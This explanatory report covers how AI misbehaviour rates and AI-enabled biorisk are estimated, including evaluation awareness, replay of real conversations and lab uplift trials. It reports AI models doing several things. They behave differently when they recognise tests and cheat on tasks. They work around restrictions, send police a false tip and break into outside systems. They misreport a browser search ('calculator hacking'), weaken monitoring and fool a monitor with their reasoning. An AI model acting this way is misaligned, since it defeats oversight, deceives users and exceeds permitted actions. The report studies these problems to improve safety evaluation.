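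Two cases support that explanation. The security company AISLE reported that even some small, freely available AI models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had already used several AI scanners, which may have left little to find. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview is very good at finding flaws, but so were earlier AI models. It thinks Mythos Preview's advantage probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. To measure any further gain, someone would have to test old and new AI models on the same code with the same budget.

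## Estimating how often AI models will misbehave after release

All of these forecasts concern what AI models can do. Before releasing a model, a company also has to estimate how often it will do something it shouldn't, such as deceive a user or give dangerous instructions. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means only that the model scored better on tests somebody built. A company may have to draw conclusions about millions or billions of uses from a few thousand test results.

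### Zero failures in a thousand tests

Suppose a company runs 1,000 tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 0.3% is the 95% upper bound. For a large number of tests n with no failures, the bound is about 3/n.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures the bound allows in ten million uses |
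|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 10 million | 0.00003% | 3 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the tests alone can't show that. Even if the company ran as many tests as there will be uses, it couldn't rule out a few failures.

The bound also assumes that each test is an independent random draw from the requests users will make. Running ten prompts 100 times each gives 1,000 results but little information about any other prompt.

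### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure a query's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This gives more information than recording whether one answer was harmful. Two queries may both look safe after one try, even if one produces a harmful answer once in a thousand tries and the other once in a billion. Testers can estimate the elicitation probability by sampling many answers. They can also calculate the chance of one specific harmful answer from the probabilities the AI model gives to each word.

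The method then extrapolates from the riskiest queries in the test. Let p be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Jones and colleagues convert p into a score, ψ, and assume that the score follows a straight line:

ψ = −log(−log p)

log(1/n) = aψ + b

The researchers fit the constants a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums. In this theory, the top end of most distributions approaches one of three shapes, and they assume the Gumbel distribution. Along this line, each tenfold increase in n multiplies log p by the same fraction.

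In a simplified example, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of this probability goes from −6 to −4, so each further tenfold increase in rarity multiplies the logarithm by two-thirds. The last column of the table repeats the forecast with the second measurement changed to one in 30,000.

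| One query in | Elicitation probability | With a lower second measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% | 0.003% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| 1 million (forecast) | 6.5% | 1.4% |

In both cases, testing 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly have shown no failures. Yet the method forecasts that the riskiest query in a million would produce a failure about once in 15 tries in one case and once in 70 in the other.

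Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast how likely the most effective of 10,000 to 90,000 other queries was to elicit the information. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the sampled queries' scores.

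The individual errors varied widely around that average. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but if the average describes the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of those misses probably concerned tiny probabilities, since the average error was less than two percentage points. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method, which matters because an underestimate gives a company false confidence.

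Small risks can also add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%. Forecasts of this total risk based on 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

The researchers also forecast how often a developer's standing instructions would lead an AI model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. When none of the tested instructions had raised the probability of that answer above 50%, the forecasts were off by an average of 14 percentage points, a modest improvement over the simpler method's 18. An AI model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it would do in open-ended work.

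Jones and colleagues forecast at most about 1,000 times beyond the size of the test, because they needed real answers to check the forecasts against. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion means forecasting a million times beyond it. They expect the trend to continue, but in one experiment their forecasts were slightly too high, and the error grew the further they extrapolated. They also drew the test and later queries from the same source. Results against fixed attacks overstate how safe an AI model is against people who adapt their attacks.

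### When the mix of requests changes

A company's test requests usually differ from those its users make. Suppose an AI model fails on 0.1% of ordinary requests and 5% of unusual ones. If unusual requests are more common in use than in testing, the failure rate measured in testing will tend to be lower than the rate after release.

| Kind of request | Failure rate | Share in testing | Share in use |
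|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 95% | 70% |
| Unusual | 5% | 5% | 30% |
| Overall failure rate | | 0.35% | 1.57% |

The AI model fails four and a half times as often in use as in testing, although it behaves the same way on each kind of request.

If the company knows the mix of requests in actual use, it can correct the estimate by counting each unusual test six times (30/5) and each ordinary one 0.74 times (70/95). On average this gives the right answer, 1.57%. But 1,000 tests include only 50 unusual requests, and nearly all of the estimate depends on the two or three failures expected among them. There is about an 8% chance that the 50 requests produce no failures, in which case the reweighted estimate would typically be below 0.1%. Splitting the 1,000 tests evenly between the two kinds of request would cut the standard error from 0.9 percentage points to 0.3.

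Reweighting test results to match real use can't correct for kinds of request that nobody tested. If 2% of real requests belong to an untested kind on which the model fails half the time, they cause failures in 1% of all uses, and nobody could predict those failures from the other results. The reweighted estimate can also be wrong if the company misjudges the mix of requests, or if the unusual requests in real use are harder than those in the test.

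Estimates of how often AI models misbehave can depend heavily on which sessions are sampled. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents. In a public dataset, agents seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of sessions. Among staff at Transluce, which ran the study, the rate rounded to 0.0% over 3,671 sessions. The pooled rate is about 1.1%, which doesn't describe either group. The sessions also involved different AI models, so differences between users may not explain the whole gap.

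Conformal prediction is a related technique that puts a margin of error around each prediction. Suppose a tool predicts how harmful human reviewers will judge each answer to be. The company compares the tool's predictions with reviewers' scores in testing, finds the margin that covers 95% of the errors, and applies it to every new prediction. If new cases come from the same mix as the test cases, the margins will include the reviewers' scores at least 95% of the time, apart from a small adjustment for sample size. This holds however inaccurate the tool is, because larger errors in testing produce wider margins.

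The guarantee can still hold under a covariate shift, in which the mix of requests changes but the outcomes for each kind of request don't. The company has to weight the test errors correctly, as in the example above. Without weights, the margins could cover every ordinary request and no unusual ones, which would give 95% coverage in testing but only 70% in use. Weighting brings coverage in use back to 95%, but only on average over all requests, so the margins could still miss one unusual request in six.

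### What past behaviour can't determine

Reweighting needs at least some results from the new conditions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer can work out without such results. They assume an AI system that always chooses the action it expects to turn out best and has learned exactly what each action leads to in its original setting. The observer sees all of the system's choices and their results in that setting, but not the internal picture of cause and effect the system relies on.

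Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. In the original setting, 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. Among those patients, A works for everyone and B for half. A hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who all take a second drug that makes their blood pressure healthy. The other 60% of the original patients had unhealthy blood pressure, and nobody has seen how either treatment works for such people after a drug corrects it. A may therefore not be the better choice for the hospital's patients, even though it worked better for those whose blood pressure was already healthy.

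The data are therefore consistent with a success rate in the new setting of 40% to 100% for A and 20% to 80% for B. An internal picture in which A would work for 80% of the new patients and B for 20% fits all the data, but so does one in which A would work for 40% and B for 80%. The observer can't tell which picture the AI has learned, so they can't predict which treatment it will choose.

Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can rule out an action after such a change if and only if the worst case for some other action is better than the best case for this one. Let q be the share of original patients with healthy blood pressure. A's worst case is q, and B's best case is q/2 + (1 − q), so the observer can rule out B only if q is more than two-thirds. The new condition must therefore already have been common in the old setting. The paper also shows that an observer can't infer from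 behaviour alone how fair or harmful an AI system expects its own decisions to be.

These are limits on certainty, so an observer with good reason to think one internal picture more likely can still estimate probabilities. A company can also test the AI in the new setting or study its internal workings. But a long record of good behaviour in one setting doesn't by itself guarantee good behaviour in another, even if the AI makes no mistakes in the first.

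### Tests that AI models recognise

If an AI model can tell that it is being tested, the test differs from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to label transcripts of its own behaviour as tests or real use. It labelled 99% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It mentioned being in a safety test, without being asked, in 27% of the tests for scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims) and 0.02% of real conversations.

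These rates don't show how far a test result is from the truth. Suppose an AI model recognises a share r of tests. It misbehaves at rate a when it recognises a test and at rate b otherwise. The test then measures

ra + (1 − r)b,

while the company wants to know b. If recognising a test cuts misbehaviour to a fifth, and the AI model recognises 43% of tests, the true rate is about 1.5 times the measured one. If it recognises 99% of tests, the true rate is nearly five times the measured one. If recognition has no effect on behaviour, the measured rate is correct however often the AI model recognises tests.

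Companies publish more about how often AI models recognize tests than about how that recognition affects the results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the safety report Anthropic released with the model. In 43% of audit transcripts, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal state linked its recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema found little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Readers therefore know that recognition may have distorted many of the results, but they can't correct for it.

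Another LessWrong user, peralice, estimated the effect in a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time on a task designed to tempt it into cheating, but 7% of the time when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, so its low rate on obvious traps may partly reflect an ability to spot them. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

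In experiments at Apollo Research, removing an AI model's awareness of being tested also increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it. The group's Marius Hobbhahn described the results in a 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*.

However, recognizing a test can also make an AI model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six AI models in safety tests and in similar real situations, where the models met warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test had no significant effect. Telling it the test's true purpose or a false one produced large changes, in opposite directions.

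This may help explain peralice's result, because the added line about the benchmark measuring behaviour was a strong hint about its purpose. It may also explain why the direction of the error varies. For example, an AI model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning it would follow in real use.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by building tests from real conversations. They took recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the unreleased AI model write the next reply. Another AI model then graded the replies for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies was the forecast for real use, which the researchers checked after the release by grading real conversations in the same way.

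GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of these replayed conversations as tests, about the same rate as for real ones. The method also covers situations that no test designer would think of. In a retrospective check, it would have revealed a new problem in GPT-5.1 before release, which the researchers call calculator hacking: the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something.

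The main trial covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4. The researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, but they had updated the method after the model's release, so the forecasts weren't quite made in advance. They compared their method with two alternatives. One used "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier AI models misbehave. The other assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous AI model.

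| Kinds of misbehaviour compared | Replay closer to the real rate | Alternative closer |
|---|---|---|
| Disallowed content, against challenging prompts | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| All kinds, against no change | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, against no change | 8 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| Real rate changed less, against no change | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

On the researchers' chosen scoring rule, replay did no better overall than assuming no change. Assuming no change is hard to beat when most rates hardly change, as participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament also found. Replay is more useful when a rate changes substantially, which is when a company most needs a warning, but nobody knows for certain before a release which rates will change.

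Replay was better than challenging prompts at predicting whether misbehaviour would rise or fall. Across several releases, the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and challenging prompts did so in seven.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. An ordinary test of 1,000 replies would have done little better, because at the real rate it would find no cases about 70% of the time.

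To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. A perfect replay would have produced the same rate of misbehavior as real use. The rates differed, and most of the largest errors came from this mismatch, not from changes in what users asked. Without it, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers think the mismatch arose mainly because they generated replies with different software from the software ChatGPT uses, and they have since fixed this. Forecasts for later releases will show whether the fix was enough.

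Replay is harder when an AI model works with tools, because its actions depend on files and websites that may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another AI model imitate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original conversation, the old code and records of past tool use, an AI judge could hardly tell the simulation from real use. The judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% without those aids.

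The forecasts apply only to the kinds of conversation in the sample, which left out business accounts and conversations with attached files. New features could also lead people to use the AI model in ways that old conversations don't represent. Replaying old conversations is also likely to miss very rare failures. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately oversampling risky conversations and then reweighting the results to correct for it.

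As OpenAI acknowledges, outside evaluators generally can't see private conversations, so they can't repeat these forecasts. Williams and colleagues therefore also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The typical error was a factor of 2.44, up from 1.75 with private conversations. In 64% of comparisons, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two AI models would misbehave more, which is better than chance but a weak basis for a release decision. A public collection of more recent conversations might give better forecasts.

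### Actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described Claude models exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

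In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. In July it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police a made-up tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". Whoever wrote the instructions tried to anticipate harmful actions but missed this one. The police website marked the tip as spam, and officers learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

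According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic describes most of the behaviours as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. A test that includes only tasks a model can complete would rarely reveal this.

Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than four earlier incidents, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it on. In a September assessment, Anthropic wrote that it had not anticipated these incidents in its testing before release. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

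Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe as the four incidents, which involved seven runs, or about one in 70 million transcripts. But when it recreated the kind of exercise involved in the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

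The two rates are compatible, because the overall rate is the share of uses in which such a situation arises multiplied by how often the AI model then misbehaves. If the model misbehaves in 80% of these situations and they arise once in a million uses, there will be about 0.8 failures per million uses. If they arise once in a thousand uses, there will be about 800 per million. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is a reasonable judgement, but it depends on how people will use the AI model, and we can't infer that from a rate measured inside the exercise.

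Anthropic also revised its explanation of the incidents. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures, since Claude kept referring to the internet as a simulation. After rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and examining the models' internal states, it concluded that their reasoning had been biased towards believing this. Anthropic now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

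One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it wrongly concluded from the AI model's same written reasoning that the environment was simulated. A failure rate estimated with such a monitor can therefore be too low even if the sample of conversations is perfect.

The 30% figure for the newer AI models is uncertain for a related reason. These models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in the recreated exercise, so their behaviour on the real internet could be better or worse. Anthropic has turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring works. This prevents further accidents but makes the tests less like real use.

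## Expert estimates of AI's effect on the risk of a human-caused epidemic

An AI model can also contribute to harm by doing what its user asks. Companies and governments are particularly worried that AI could help someone with little training make a biological weapon. There is no record of such attacks from which to calculate a rate, so researchers estimate the risk by asking experts how likely a disaster is and how much a given AI capability would change their answer.

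*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters. Respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated how that chance would change in 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a given capability by early 2026.

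| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a written test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The generalist forecasters gave similar answers. In the influenza scenario, the experts thought safeguards would remove about 90% of the added risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, these safeguards were protection against jailbreaks (prompts that get round an AI model's restrictions), a rule that companies keep the weights of leading AI models private, and a legal duty for DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The 0.4% estimate therefore doesn't apply if anyone can download a sufficiently capable AI model.

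The experts' answers are somewhat inconsistent. An AI model could do well on a written test and still be little help in a laboratory, whereas the influenza scenario assumes that the AI's help is effective. Yet the experts' median risk estimate was slightly higher for the written test (1.5%) than for the influenza scenario (1.25%). With only 46 experts, that difference may mean nothing, but one would expect the estimate for the influenza scenario to be clearly higher. Perhaps the experts took a high test score as a sign that the AI could do much more.

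### A condition met years early

The written test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes as covering laboratory methods and troubleshooting but leaving out explicitly hazardous material. Most respondents thought AI wouldn't match the best of five teams of virologists on it until after 2030. The researchers then checked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level by April 2025.

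An overall estimate should equal the average of the conditional estimates, weighted by how likely each condition is. If the risk is 1.5% with the capability and 0.3% without it, and there is a 50% chance that the capability exists, the overall estimate should be 0.9%. Once a test confirms that the capability exists, the overall estimate should rise to 1.5%.

The 0.3% was the experts' overall estimate, so it should already have included some chance that AI would pass the test by early 2026. That chance can't have been more than 20%, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. A chance that low fits their expectation that AI would gain the capability after 2030, and it means they should have raised their estimate a lot after the news. If every expert had adopted their own conditional answer, the new median would have been 1.5%.

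Experts have a respectable reason to change their estimates by less than that. An expert who imagined AI passing the test by early 2026 was probably imagining very fast progress overall, but o3 passed it without most of the other changes the expert associated with such progress. The expert could reasonably conclude that the test was easier than it had seemed. But in that case the 1.5% was never a reliable guide to the risk after a pass, and anyone planning to act on such an estimate would want to know that beforehand.

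### A later survey

In the second half of 2025, the institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though AI had passed the virology test months earlier and this survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. A quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, so an answer of 1.5% would have been in the top quarter.

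This suggests, but doesn't prove, that forecasters as a group didn't make the update that the first survey implied. The two panels differed in membership and composition, and it's unclear how many people answered both surveys. Some forecasters may also have thought that safeguards had offset the new danger. Companies had strengthened theirs by then, and Anthropic did so as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4. But the first panel's 0.4% estimate assumed compulsory screening of DNA orders in addition to company safeguards.

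The same forecasters predicted that AI would more than double novices' success in a laboratory trial then under way, so doubt about whether AI would help in practice doesn't explain the low figure either. They apparently thought laboratory skill was only one of several obstacles to an epidemic, or had already counted AI's help in their 0.3% estimate.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes that trial. The non-profit Active Site ran it, with part of the funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies. Righetti, who had worked on the first survey, was a senior author of the paper.

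The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI. The AI models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and GPT-5 was added for the last two weeks.

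Participants had equipment, materials and goals, but no instructions. The preregistered main measure was whether they completed three core tasks that stand in for parts of constructing a virus. The tasks used low-risk materials, and the scientists who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the completion rate for each task.

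| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

On the main measure, people with AI succeeded 0.79 times as often as people without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter of what it was without AI, or raising it to about 2.6 times that rate.

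The two groups had only nine successes between them, which is very few to compare. Participants could attempt virus production only after passing cell culture, so finishing the core tasks meant succeeding at both cloning and virus production. If success at those two tasks had been unrelated, about two people in each group would have managed both. The actual numbers were higher, presumably because the same few able people tended to succeed at everything. One or two more such people in either group would have changed the result.

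The trial still provided evidence against a large effect. With the unaided success rate set to whatever value fits each hypothesis best, the trial's counts are about two and a half times as likely if AI makes no difference as if it doubles the success rate, and more than 30 times as likely as if it multiplies the rate by five. The trial should have substantially reassured someone worried about a fivefold effect from mid-2025 AI models, but only slightly reassured someone worried about a doubling.

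Hong and colleagues also looked for smaller effects. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. By pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis is more precise than the raw counts for hard tasks because it treats AI's effects on different tasks as related. The researchers chose it after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence of a benefit than a planned analysis would have been.

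### How forecasters took the result

Parry and colleagues had asked for predictions before anyone knew the outcome.

| Group | Predicted success with AI | Predicted success without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| All 77 forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists had the most relevant knowledge and made the least accurate estimates, though there were only 17 of them. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

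The surveyed experts thought AI was years away from matching virologists on written tests when it was months away at most. They also thought AI would help novices in the laboratory much more than it did. These errors push estimates of the overall risk in opposite directions, so they partly cancel out.

Three months after the first round, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's result. Their median estimate of the risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. A forecaster who moved from 0.3% to 0.2% would be treating the result as about one and a half times as likely if there is no epidemic as if there is one. This change is modest, but a small trial of one kind of user doesn't justify a large one.

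The forecasters also estimated what the risk would be if a repeat with newer AI models had a different outcome. Their median estimate would rise to 0.7% if 25% of people with AI succeeded and 5% of people without it did, and to 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded at the core tasks. A fivefold benefit in the laboratory would therefore roughly double their estimate, while the first panel had said that a good score on a written test would multiply theirs by five. The laboratory result would be much more direct evidence of the danger, so it's hard to see why it should count for less. The second panel's answers are more believable, partly because its members had just seen how little a written score can mean in practice.

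### Written tasks and company trials

One other trial shows the gap between written and practical work especially clearly because it used AI models from the same period. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with an expert comparison, novices with AI outperformed experts who had only the internet.

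Those novices used o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a few used Claude Opus 4. So similar AI models multiplied accuracy on written problems by about four and success on laboratory tasks by perhaps 1.4. The two ratios aren't on the same scale, but the models' age can't explain the difference.

AI models working alone often did even better than novices with AI. People therefore lost some of the benefit when they used the models poorly, and again when they had to turn a good answer into physical work. Similarly, members of the public failed to benefit from much of an AI model's medical knowledge when they asked it about their symptoms. A written test of the AI model alone doesn't measure either loss.

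Most company trials don't test whether AI helps with laboratory work, because their participants only write plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials showed notable uplift. But with ten people in each group, the 95% interval around a difference in average scores extends nearly one standard deviation either way, so such a trial can detect only large effects.

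Earlier trials found less benefit from AI than Anthropic did. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 produced at most a mild improvement that could have been due to chance, and a RAND exercise that found no significant difference in viability between attack plans made with and without AI. Both used much weaker models than Anthropic did, so the three results don't contradict each other.

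Anthropic's own assessment has since become more definite. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, the company judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The first judgement is about the kind of person Active Site tested, but the model was released a year after that trial ended.

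### Two readings of the trial

On one reading, the written virology test overstated the danger because the AI ability it measures, though real, does not address the main obstacle for a novice. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people get from practice and find hard to put into words. Participants' experience fits this reading. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, and people who used AI more were not clearly better at cell culture. During the trial, AI users came to see it as less useful, while non-users increasingly thought it would have helped them.

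The other reading is that the trial was too small, and its AI models too old, for the result to be reassuring. The planners had assumed that about 19% of people would succeed without AI. At the actual rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. One of the researchers, writing for METR (2026), notes that four new leading AI models came out during the trial. Users may also have gotten less from the models than they could have, since 40% never uploaded an image for the AI to examine.

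New evidence for this second reading came in November 2026. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined participants' notebooks and their conversations with AI. They focused on a step in the cloning task that people could do entirely at a computer, choosing which materials to combine and how. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Many of these people had also requested wrong materials and then used them.

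| People in the AI group | Number |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested any materials for the cloning task | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Among people who got the computer work right, 41% succeeded (12 of 29), compared with 21% on the original count (12 of 56). Rodriguez and colleagues found that the AI models had often given wrong advice on the computer work, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. If all 60 people had received correct advice and then succeeded at the 41% rate, the group's success rate at cloning would have been about 32% instead of 16%. That estimate is probably too high, because people who spotted bad advice were likely to be more capable in the laboratory too.

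This weakens the argument from tacit knowledge but doesn't refute it. Most people failed even with the right materials and method. But cell culture, which experts had expected to depend heavily on hands-on experience, was easier for beginners than the planners had thought. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Brent and McKelvey (2025) warn in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security.

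The trial therefore supports only the conclusion that mid-2025 AI models didn't greatly increase what beginners could achieve in eight weeks. How far this should lower an estimate of epidemic risk depends on how much help would be dangerous. Suppose an expert's 1.5% was the average of two equally likely cases: a 2.7% risk if the test score reflects real help in the laboratory, and a 0.3% risk if it doesn't. The trial should lower that estimate to about 0.4% if help becomes dangerous when it increases success fivefold, but only to about 1% if a doubling is enough.

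*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* offers a more direct way to connect laboratory results with risk. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI raised the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points and also helped them plan an attack. The tasks in Active Site's trial were easier than making influenza, yet the upper end of the 95% interval for the difference in success rates was only about seven percentage points. AI models of that period therefore probably didn't provide the ten-point increase, although a determined attacker might take longer than the trial's eight weeks.

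### A trial that could decide between them

Repeating the trial with current AI models would help most. A trial of the same size would have more than a 90% chance of detecting a rise in success from 5% to 25%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, it would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as before. If success with AI rose to 25%, that would mean the reassuring 2025 result was mostly due to older AI models. If it stayed near 7% in the larger trial even though the models gave correct advice, that would mean written tests greatly overstate the practical danger.

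Adding a group that works from expert-written instructions would make the result easier to interpret. If that group also mostly failed, the obstacle would have to be a lack of hands-on skill rather than poor advice. If it mostly succeeded while people with AI failed, the problem would be the AI models or how people used them.

The first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. The researcher writing for METR thinks skilled staff are a bigger constraint than money and proposes running such trials about twice a year, between the quicker tests that companies run on every new AI model. The researcher also points out that the first trial included only novices. Whether AI helps teams of experts design something new is harder to test and possibly more important.

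Parry and colleagues' forecasters expect little change. Their median prediction is that 7% of people with AI would succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of their predictions for 2026 runs from 6% to 7.5%, a difference of about one person in a group of 77. They agree this closely even though their previous median was five times too high.

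## Rules for releasing AI models when the estimates are uncertain

A company with a finished AI model has to release it, restrict it or hold it back, whether or not experts agree about the danger. The simplest rule compares the expected loss with the benefit. Let p be the probability that releasing now causes a disaster that waiting would avoid, C the cost of that disaster, and B the benefit of releasing now over waiting. The company should release if

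p × C < B, which is the same as p < B/C.

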